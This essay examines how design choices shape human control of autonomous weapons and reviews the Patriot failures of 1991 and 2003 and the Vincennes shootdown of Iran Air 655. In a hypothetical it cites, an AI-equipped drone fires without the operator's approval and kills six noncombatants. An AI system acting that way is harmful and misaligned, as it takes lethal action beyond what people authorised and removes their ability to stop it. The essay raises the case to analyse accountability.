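# How design choices shape the battlefield performance and human control of autonomous weapons

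## Design choices and human control: the basic terms

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have long used simple ones, such as landmines and, in automatic mode, the rapid-firing guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. They are now adding machine-learning software, using these weapons against more kinds of target, and buying ones that search for an enemy rather than wait for one to arrive, as older ones did.

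Much of what an autonomous weapon does in combat results from design choices. These are decisions that limit how the weapon can behave or how others can use it, and people make them when they set its requirements, engineer it, test it and approve it. Those choices constrain both the commander, who decides whether, where and under what limits to use the weapon, and the operator, who activates it, supervises it or can stop it. Human control means people's ability to determine what the weapon attacks, when and where, and to prevent or stop an attack.

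Since 2014, states have discussed how much of that ability people must keep. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026, states gave an expert group two more years to work out an international instrument, but did not give it a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

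### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition depends on what the weapon does after activation. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, uses the American government's wording, which is close to the definition above. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, also describes the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A sensor may register heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals, and the weapon's software or fuse compares the reading with a target profile, a general description of the thing to attack, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the attack. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly which object it will hit, or the precise time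 and place. This process does not require artificial intelligence, since a mine's target profile can be a weight.

Operating a weapon from a distance is different from giving it autonomy. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that a human operator may make every decision about targets and force when using a remotely operated drone. For example, an operator on another continent might pick out a lorry on a video feed and release a missile at it.

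It is harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from those that attack only what a person has chosen but reach the target by themselves. If a gunner picked out a tank, the ICRC does not count the missile fired at it as autonomous, even if the missile steers, corrects its course and holds its aim without help. The ICRC's definition covers only weapons that select a target and apply force to it by themselves, so navigating or locking on to a target that somebody has already designated is not enough.

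Negotiators in Geneva have had to define how specific the person's choice of targets must be. Under the expert group's *Rolling Text* of December 2025, a draft since superseded by the report the group adopted in September 2026, a weapon is not excluded from the definition merely because an operator sets the parameters of its targets. According to a UN transcript, the chair explained that the choice belongs to the people planning an attack if they have themselves determined a group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system is autonomous. For example, people have chosen the targets if they specify "the six tanks our scouts are watching at the bridge", but a system sent to attack "any tank in this valley before dusk" is autonomous, even if someone has mapped the valley's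 boundaries precisely.

In practice, the distinction between autonomous and non-autonomous weapons is less clear. A missile that loses track of its target tank in smoke may then lock onto a different tank. Many weapons also have several modes, only some of which are autonomous.

### From requirement to software update

Suppose an army wants a loitering munition to use against tanks. This type of weapon flies over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it. Military staff and procurement officials first write the requirement, which sets out the threat, the task and the conditions for which industry is to build the weapon. They decide that the targets are tanks, that the weapon must work in open country and under radio jamming, and perhaps that it must stay in the air for an hour. If they leave out the tractors that use the same fields, engineers have little reason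 to collect pictures of tractors, and testers have little reason to drive one through the trial. Partly for this reason, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, recommends that states consider human control as early as research and acquisition.

Engineers, data scientists and software designers then turn the requirement into a machine. They choose the sensors, which determine what the weapon can detect. A heat camera, for example, can detect a warm engine but not a white flag. They also write the target profile. If the munition uses machine learning, they use a set of examples, called training data, to build a classifier, which is software that assigns a detected object to a category such as tank or lorry. They then set a threshold, the classifier score above which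 an object counts as a target. Lowering the threshold means that fewer tanks escape but more tractors are attacked, and raising it has the opposite effect. Choosing the threshold therefore requires a judgement about how much worse one error is than the other, which engineering cannot provide.

At the same stage, developers decide what operators and commanders will be able to learn and do. They decide whether the weapon has a radio link, how far the link reaches, and whether it carries video or only a stop command. They design the operator's display, including whether it shows how uncertain a classification is. They also decide which time and area limits a commander can enter, and the largest values the software will accept.

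Designers also have to decide what a weapon does when a part of it fails. A munition that loses its link can carry on, fly home, or destroy itself. One that carries on is more useful against an enemy who jams radio signals, but nobody can call it back. If a sensor is blinded or damaged, the software can either hold fire when a reading is doubtful or work with whatever data remain. Boulanin and colleagues list deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms among the controls that a weapon may need. Somebody has to ask for these early, because a soldier in the field cannot add a stop command to a weapon that has no receiver.

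According to the ICRC's analysis, several of these decisions must all be right. The target profile must describe actual military objectives. The sensor must detect the features in the profile accurately, the software or fuse must respond to them reliably, and the munition must hit what it has selected. Even a perfect sensor will detect the wrong things if the profile is carelessly defined.

Testing comes next and overlaps with engineering in most programmes. Test staff check whether the weapon meets its written specification (verification) and whether it does what its users need in the conditions of use (validation). In operational testing, typical users try the weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat. The people in charge decide which conditions to reproduce, how many trials are enough, and which faults the engineers must fix. Lawyers examine whether the state could use the weapon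 lawfully, and senior officials approve it, send it back or attach conditions. Deveraux notes that in the United States, approval to develop such a weapon passes through several undersecretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Once the munition reaches a unit, the commander decides whether it suits a given mission. The commander also sets the search area, hours of operation and target categories, within the limits the software allows, and makes sure the unit is trained. The operator activates the munition and, if the communications link allows, monitors it and can call off an attack.

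Software updates can change how a weapon behaves. Developers may retrain the classifier, add a target profile or change the threshold, and an operator who is used to the old version may misjudge the new one because its name and casing are the same. Commanders therefore have to oversee updates and arrange new tests, and a substantial change may require a new legal review. Some machine-learning designs also adjust their own functioning after activation, so the weapon's behaviour changes without anyone having approved the particular change. The ICRC considers that such weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature, because a user could not foresee their effects.

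### What is fixed, what users can set and what they can still change

The most important thing about any of these choices for a commander or an operator is when it can no longer be changed. Some features are fixed during development, so people in the field have to accept them or not use the weapon. Users can set others before an engagement, and a few can still be changed after it begins.

| When the choice closes | Everyday military example | Who decides |
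|---|---|---|
| Fixed in development | The weight that sets off a mine's fuse | Engineers, working from the requirement |
| Set before an engagement | The sector and hours in which an air-defence gun may fire automatically | The commander |
| Changeable once it has begun | The command that stops a warship's close-in gun | The operator |

Designers set these boundaries during development. An operator can stop the ship's gun because its designers included a stop command and a crew position from which to give it. Most mines have no equivalent. Soldiers choose where to lay them, and the fuse then works regardless of who triggers it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes "control-by-design", the limits on behaviour that people build into a weapon beforehand, from "finger on the button" control, the ability to end an engagement under way, and notes that earlier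 design may also determine the second. Control in use is broader than "finger on the button" control, because it covers the decisions commanders and operators make when they deploy, activate and supervise the weapon.

Most autonomous weapons now in service leave people a role at every stage. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost all have an operator who can intervene in real time. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC worries that loitering munitions, swarms and the growing use of AI in targeting are eroding these practices.

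### "Meaningful human control" and Trabucco's account

The phrase "meaningful human control", which has dominated the debate, comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, recounts its origin in *What is meaningful human control anyway*, an essay for the Modern War Institute. In a 2013 report, the organisation named three elements of such control. First, operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its consequences.

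In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for delegates in Geneva, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes reduced the case for meaningful human control to two premises. The first is that most people find a machine that applies force with no human control at all unacceptable. The second is that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise is more demanding because it rules out many arrangements in which a person still fires the weapon.

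Meaningful human control was never an argument for direct physical control, insists one writer who did early work on the concept, in a piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, though the phrase is commonly read to mean that somebody must approve every shot. As early as 2015, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security counted appropriate design and testing, together with operator training, among the things that keep a weapon controllable (CNAS, 2015).

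Trabucco develops this idea into a full account in a series in the journal *International Law Studies*, which covers design, deployment and tactical engagement in turn. She summarises it in an essay for Just Security, *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. She argues that control is a series of judgments that different people embed in a weapon over its life, and that it is a mistake to look for it in one person at one moment.

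Developers exercise judgment when they select a learning technique, compile and clean the training data, and design the display. Unrepresentative training data can lead to systematic misidentification, so a decision about data may later cause a legal failure. When lawyers become involved late, engineers have already made some of the legal choices without realising it. Commanders exercise judgment when they decide to deploy the weapon, limit it to an area, a period or a category of target, and train the unit. Their knowledge is incomplete because no test programme covers everything an adaptable enemy may do. Operators guide the weapon by authorising updates or adjustments, monitor it, and stop engagements that are going wrong.

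Trabucco thinks that operators may "in some ways" have the least control of all, although the public usually sees them as the real safeguard. They tire during long, uneventful watches and fall behind when events move at machine speed. They tend to over-rely on the machine, accepting its output when the evidence at hand should lead them to reject it. The display may also sway them. Trabucco's earlier essay suggests that an operator told that a target has a 95 per cent probability of being hostile may respond differently from one told that it has a 5 per cent probability of not being hostile.

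That essay opens with an invented incident. A Reaper drone equipped with AI detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It requests permission to strike, but the operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. With one second left, having received neither approval nor refusal, the drone fires, and six noncombatants die. Trabucco asks about the developers and the planner who allowed strikes in remote areas. One could also ask who decided that silence would count as permission. If the default had been to hold fire, the operator's hesitation would have prevented the attack.

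Trabucco's claim needs some care because it rests on legal analysis and familiar weaknesses of human attention, and she offers no measure for comparing the three groups. Developers influence every engagement a weapon has but cannot call any of them off, while an operator influences only a single engagement but may have the final say over it, given a working stop command, enough time and an accurate display. Which of them has less control depends on whether one counts the number of engagements influenced or the final say over one. She still calls operators essential, and in the earlier essay she stopped short of saying that all the stages together add up to meaningful control.

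### Whether programming counts as control

Deveraux more or less accepts design as human control over an attack, which goes further than agreeing that design shapes the attack. He writes that "human beings are always in control" of these weapons because they design them, give them missions and determine when and where to use them.

A human is usually described as "in the loop" if they must approve each strike, "on the loop" if they supervise and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if they do neither. Deveraux starts by objecting that these terms cover only what happens after activation. He quotes Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer who worked on AI ethics, who said that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". Deveraux argues that if the loop includes the whole process, people are involved throughout, because the weapon can strike without further approval only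 within parameters and restrictions they set. Commanders already release other destructive munitions after a trained staff has planned the attack, and in his view that planning supplies the human judgment. He also points out that armed forces handed part of the lethal work to machines generations ago, when they adopted mines and missile defences.

If control means that people's considered decisions determine what happens, decisions made during design and planning should count as human control at least as much as the final decision to fire. A designer or planner may have months, legal advice and test results, while an operator may have three seconds and a misleading screen. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, questioned the widespread belief that human control over the trigger pull removes the risks of autonomy.

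Deveraux does not think good software is enough. He finds that American policy gives little guidance on when, where and how commanders may use these weapons, and he wants certified personnel, clear authority, restrictions for each mission, and accountability when things go wrong.

The opposing argument is that programmers cannot know in advance all the facts that determine whether an attack is lawful. Boulanin and colleagues explain that programmers make their decisions before an attack, based on the intended task, the type of target and the environment they anticipate. The law, however, applies to the actual circumstances of the attack. A house is a lawful target while enemy troops use it and may cease to be one when they leave. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns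 to ordinary service before the strike. An engineer writing the target profile can describe the bus in great detail, but not who will be on it during the strike, because that has not yet been decided.

Besides recognising what is present, an attacker must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the two have no common unit. The ICRC holds that machines may carry out technical tasks, but that the people who plan, decide upon or execute an attack must judge its lawfulness in context. This judgement remains difficult even when a weapon follows fixed rules of the form "if x happens, do y", because the effects of y depend on who is nearby.

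A defender of the design view can reply that the commander who activates an autonomous weapon does not know the circumstances of the eventual strike either, so if ignorance disqualifies the programmer, it should disqualify the commander too. The ICRC partly accepts this. It treats the attack as beginning at activation, so the person activating the weapon must assess in advance every strike it might make, throughout the area and period in which it is active. It says this assessment is possible only under strict limits on targets, time, place and surroundings. The ICRC therefore requires a person close enough to the particular attack to foresee its possible outcomes, and a weapon confined tightly enough for that foresight to be useful, but it does not require human approval before each shot.

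Lawyers disagree about when an attack starts. On another interpretation, it begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. If so, any human judgment made at activation would fall outside the attack, and those who demand judgment about the particular attack would have to demand that a person be involved at the moment of selection. The design view would then need to show that a rule written long before can replace that person's judgment.

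Some writers prefer the term "command" to "control". *Meaningful human command* (2023) looks for responsibility in the directives people give in advance, just as a commander is answerable for orders that others carry out. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) would replace "control" altogether, and argues that it is paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy until they satisfy a requirement of control. The ICRC would presumably answer that the systems should not be used at all without those restrictions.

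The two camps differ less in practice than in principle. Boulanin and colleagues report that experts from both camps at a 2019 workshop in Stockholm accepted that users need, at a minimum, control over a weapon's parameters, control over the environment in which it operates, and some means of supervising it and intervening. Those who trust technology see these measures as compensating for shortcomings that better sensors and software may one day remove, while their opponents expect to need them however good the software becomes.

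## The Patriot air defence system in 1991 and 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode it is an autonomous weapon, since it selects and fires at targets unless someone stops it. In February 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an incoming Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In March and April 2003 other batteries made the opposite mistake and shot down a British and an American aircraft. In all three cases, engineers had designed the software for a different kind of war.

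### A mobile defence against Soviet aircraft

The Army began work on the concept in 1961. It wanted a mobile system to replace the fixed sites of two older missiles, Hawk and Nike Hercules, according to *Patriot*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The Army meant to use Patriot in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at medium to high altitude, at speeds up to about Mach 2 (1,500 miles an hour). A battery would operate for only a few hours in one place so that the enemy would not find it. These plans appear in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an inquiry into the 1991 failure by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress.

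A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station for the crew, eight launchers and a communications relay. Six batteries usually form a battalion, whose headquarters coordinates them and connects them to higher command. In 1991 the tracking calculations ran on a computer designed in the 1970s, which had limited precision.

The radar sends out pulses, and whatever reflects them appears as an object on the crew's screens. The crew tells the software which types of object to intercept, such as planes, cruise missiles or tactical ballistic missiles. Tactical ballistic missiles, like the Scuds that Iraq fired in 1991, are short-range rockets that climb and then fall on their target. When the radar detects something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer uses its speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. It marks out an area of sky around that point,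 called the range gate, and discards data from everywhere else. If the object appears inside the gate, the software treats it as a confirmed Scud and keeps tracking it, and the battery can fire.

Classification therefore depends largely on how an object flies, but also on whether it answers an electronic challenge. Military aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which replies to a radio signal with a code. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the lack of a reply among the characteristics by which Patriot identifies a hostile missile. A friendly aircraft with a broken IFF transmitter also has this characteristic.

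### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

The Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises each engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode, the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an early American defence against nuclear missiles. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. An engineer at one of the main contractors told him that the company had adapted the mode from Safeguard, whose computer more or less fought the battle by itself once someone authorised it to start. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for a weapon meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there was little else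 to hit and people would have accepted almost any risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where misidentification is much more likely.

The borrowed logic also gave operators very little to do between starting automatic mode and stopping it. Hawley complains that this mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which a crew can influence an engagement while leaving the rest to the computer. For example, a crew could not decide what the target was and then let the computer handle the interception.

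The Army already knew this when it put Patriot into service in January 1984. During development, some in the Army favoured automatic mode as the normal way to operate, but studies in which Hawley took part supported the opposite view. They found the software too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning that it could not deal reliably with unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's first guidance told units not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was available and because somebody might want it in certain Cold War emergencies.

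From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to defend against short-range ballistic missiles. Intercepting such a missile is too complex, and the time too short, for a person to work through each step. When crews faced Scuds in 1991, they switched the system to automatic mode.

### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Scud missile hit a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that May that the attack killed 28 people and wounded 97, and that no Patriots were fired at the missile. The GAO traced the failure to how the Patriot's computer kept time.

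The system's clock counted in tenths of a second and stored the count as a whole number. To predict a missile's position, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, which means multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic, just as one third has none in decimals. Its digits run on for ever, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Cutting the number off there made every tenth of a second too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery defending the Dhahran air base had been running for more than 100 hours, so the error had built up:

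100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud flies at about Mach 5, or 3,750 miles an hour, and covers roughly 570 metres in that time. The GAO gives a distance of 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
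|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

According to the Army office that maintained the software, Patriot would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by half or more, which happened after about 20 hours. By 100 hours the shift was five times as large. The radar could still detect the missile in its first, wide search, but the computer then looked for it in the wrong patch of sky and found nothing. The system therefore did not track the missile, so the crew had no engagement to authorise or halt.

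The clock fault would have mattered little in the war for which the Army had ordered Patriot. After four hours at one site, the clock would have been wrong by about 0.014 seconds, the time an aircraft at Mach 2 takes to fly about nine metres. In 1991 the Army kept its batteries in fixed positions around airfields, ports and cities, left them running for days, and used them against targets two and a half times as fast. The error in the gate grows with both running time and target speed, so each change increased the effect of the other.

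The assumption that batteries would run for only a few hours also slowed the response once evidence arrived. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders would not connect their portable ones because they feared this would shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did connect theirs, and on 11 February the Army's software office received Israeli data that showed a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials thought this was unusual because they assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but they did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. They could have calculated this from the Israeli data, since at that rate the shift would reach 50 per cent, enough to make the battery useless, after 20 hours.

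On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate. It did not define "very long", again because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack, because the Army needed time to arrange wartime transport.

Engineers had built the faulty conversion into the system during development, and no crew could alter it. But the crew could have removed its effect at any time before the attack by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. They would have needed to do this every few hours, but nobody had told them how long the system could run before it needed a restart.

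### What the Army concluded from 1991

The number of Scuds that Patriot hit in 1991 is still disputed, and Hawley sets the question aside. The Army was delighted with the system's performance. According to Hawley, self-congratulation led to complacency, which led to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode, despite anecdotes of near misses in which the system had misidentified friendly aircraft.

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper for the air defence community that set out the research on people and automation and urged caution. He "got nowhere" with the officials who developed the system and its training. Over the following years the Army reduced the experience and training of its Patriot crews. More than a decade later, after the events of 2003, a senior warrant officer who had helped to investigate them told Hawley that the old paper had predicted all of it. This account comes from Hawley himself,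 but the Army Research Laboratory did publish the paper in 2005.

### Nine missiles intercepted

Up to 40 American Patriot fire units (batteries) and 22 from four allied countries went to Iraq in 2003. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed their performance. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas defended by Patriot, and batteries engaged all nine. The task force counted eight successes, each observed by several other sensors, and one probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces, and the task force called the missile defence a "substantial success".

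*Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), an article on Military.com, reported a more sceptical view from Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information. She said that Patriot had faced no Scuds in 2003, only the slower Ababil-100 and al-Samoud-2, and that it could not cope with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The task force accepts that the Ababil-100 and al-Samoud-2 were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had. But it says they were still somewhat demanding targets because of their short range and the wish to intercept them high up in case they carried chemical warheads. Samson's objection limits how far one can generalise from the nine intercepts, but it does not make them failures, since the troops below would otherwise have been hit.

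The Cold War requirement was also out of date on mobility. Some batteries had to keep up with an army advancing into Iraq, and a report quoted by the Arms Control Association concluded that Patriot needed to become more mobile because American forces no longer had a "defense of Europe orientation".

### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, by British military time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit the second, ZG710, at 17,938 feet during its descent. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

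Patriot crews in this war were assigned to defend against ballistic missiles, not aircraft. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. An aircraft could therefore become a target only if the system classified it as a missile, as happened on this occasion. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, challenged it by IFF and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The Ministry of Defence says that they followed their rules of engagement.

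The British board of inquiry found several contributory factors, the first in the software. Programmers had based the criteria for an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide. This made the criteria so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria usually increase the chance of missing a real weapon, but the board evidently trusted intelligence about Iraq enough to accept that risk.

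Patriot's identification friend or foe (IFF) system could challenge aircraft in an encrypted mode (Mode 4) and an unencrypted one (Mode 1). All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, and the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack. But it found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was that the aircraft's IFF equipment had lost power, and certain power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF, but a crew who believed theirs worked would have had no reason to follow it.

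The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes might not have saved the Tornado if a power failure had disabled all of its IFF. The board suspected that poor communications had made the codes hard for the battery to obtain. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They also lacked a wider picture of the air traffic around them, which would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transmitter was not working.

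Training and airspace planning were also at fault. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and drilled them on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if this crew had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the software would probably have reclassified it. Planners wrote the procedures for returning aircraft without accounting for where the Patriot batteries were and what their missiles could reach. Ivor Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

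The crew made the final decision, but with a misleading symbol, no IFF response and a poor radio link. They had no control over the classification criteria. Before the engagement, their superiors could have held the battery back until its communications arrived, or written stricter rules for self-defence. Once the symbol appeared, the crew could wait or fire, and waiting would have seemed to them like risking their lives on the chance of a software error.

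### The American F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Automatic mode had no setting for this, so they improvised by keeping batteries in automatic mode with their launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18C back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to Hawley, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control centre, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the system fired as soon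 as a launcher was ready.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer missile that turns on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, and the PAC-3 hit White's aircraft, which was nearby, and killed him. Hawley does not believe the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft. If he is right about the false track, better IFF equipment on the F/A-18 might have made no difference, because the object on the screen was not the F/A-18.

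The official account gives less detail. According to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war, said that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how the misidentification happened. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation as saying that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better. The difference is important for judging who was in control, because in Central Command's summary an officer chose to fire at the wrong target, while in Hawley's version he did not know that he was choosing to fire.

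An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, it said, he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Central Command's spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley also thought the reprimand undeserved and attributed the board's reasoning to hindsight. Because there was an abort command, a person could in principle have stopped the attack until the very end. To use it, the director would have had to realise during the interceptor's flight that his order had launched a missile and that the target was false.

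Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response.

### Training and procedure, or design?

There is a good case that Patriot's design was sound and that people used it badly. The same hardware and software stopped nine missiles. The Army's original guidance warned against automatic mode, at least for aircraft, but the Army later relied on it anyway. Its own board of inquiry criticised crew training for stressing "rote drills" over critical thinking. Patriot's designers did not maintain the Tornado's IFF or plan its route. Even at Dhahran, where the software was plainly at fault, an instruction to restart the system every few hours would have prevented the failure.

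Hawley accepts most of these points, and his main complaint is about training. He writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever controls the crew has. But he no longer knows what training would be good enough, given the lapses of attention that Trabucco also describes and that experiments on over-reliance have found. The general who commissioned his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to ask crews to supervise such a system reliably.

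The reply is weakest on the second shooting. Commanders had recognised the danger after the Tornado was shot down and changed the procedure. Because the software offered no better safeguard, they used the launchers' readiness setting to prevent unintended firing. As a result, an order to ready the launchers also gave the system permission to fire. A better-trained director might have remembered this, but a designer could have removed the need to remember by giving automatic mode a separate command to hold fire until a person had confirmed the target.

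The Defense Science Board task force also looked beyond training and identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Second, air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 there were nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights.

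The sensible default depends on that ratio. If a battery faces dozens of incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft, nearly everything the software labels a missile will be one, and a crew that pauses to check will let some through. In 2003 the two aircraft were a tiny fraction of all flights, but they were two of the eleven targets Patriot fired at, according to Hawley and the task force. The Army had trained its crews to trust the software because the automatic mode would have been pointless without that trust. This training was at fault, but the design depended on it, and a crew taught to be sceptical would still have had one minute and few means of checking. The task force asked for more operator control, which it said would require changes to the software and displays as well as to training.

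More human control immediately limited Patriot's ability to defend against ballistic missiles. After the second shooting, the US Air Force, which controls the use of large air defence missiles, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own decision, even in self-defence, and required specific approval for every engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, and Hawley says the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley does not oppose automatic operation as such, and thinks it clearly necessary against a salvo large enough to overwhelm human operators.

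In the following years, the Army added checks on the decision to fire, trained crews on incidents like those of 2003, and taught them to question the system's classifications. Hawley, writing in 2017, thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong. But courses had not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other posts before they were really proficient.

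He says the design problems persisted because of how the Pentagon buys weapons. Officials fix detailed requirements at the start, development proceeds in one direction, and most serious evaluation waits until the system is nearly complete, when there is seldom time or money to rethink it. He calls this an "irreversible waterfall" and says it still applied to Patriot and to the programmes meant to succeed it. Crews still had incidents like those of 2003 when tests of new Patriot software departed from the script.

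## Operator displays: Iran Air Flight 655 and later experiments

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with two missiles, killing 290 people. The airliner was climbing out of Bandar Abbas on its way to Dubai, and the crew mistook it for a fighter. They did so even though the readings on their screens were mostly correct, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 fired at a false symbol.

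The fullest account of those minutes is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His analysts had the ship's data tapes, so they could compare the system's second-by-second record with what the crew said they had seen.

### How a crew sets Aegis in advance

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, which connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. The U.S. Navy commissioned the first Aegis ship in 1983. According to Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, it takes seconds for the radar to detect an approaching object, software to merge data from several sensors into one record (a track), and operators to select a weapon.

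Crews can automate parts of this sequence beforehand by entering rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. A general specification for American warship manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, covers doctrine that a crew enters by hand to adjust the system's automatic reactions, and manual, semi-automatic and automatic ways of assigning weapons to threats. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains that Aegis crews can write rules for particular kinds of threat and then choose how much the system does when a track fits them. In its most automatic setting, Aegis is an autonomous weapon that fires without further human action unless the crew stops it.

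The rules on the *Vincennes* that morning were much more limited. One made the system send an electronic identification challenge once a minute to every track beyond five nautical miles. Another labelled a track "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, which no airliner does. Others were meant to alert the crew to objects approaching within certain distances, but none went off during the engagement. The ship also had two rapid-firing guns for close defence. One was broken, and the crew had left the other in automatic mode with its "hold fire" control on.

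People took every step towards firing at Flight 655, so Aegis was not acting as an autonomous weapon. Only the captain and his tactical action officer had authority to release weapons, and the captain turned the firing key himself. But he depended on Aegis, and on the people reading its screens, for nearly everything he knew about the aircraft.

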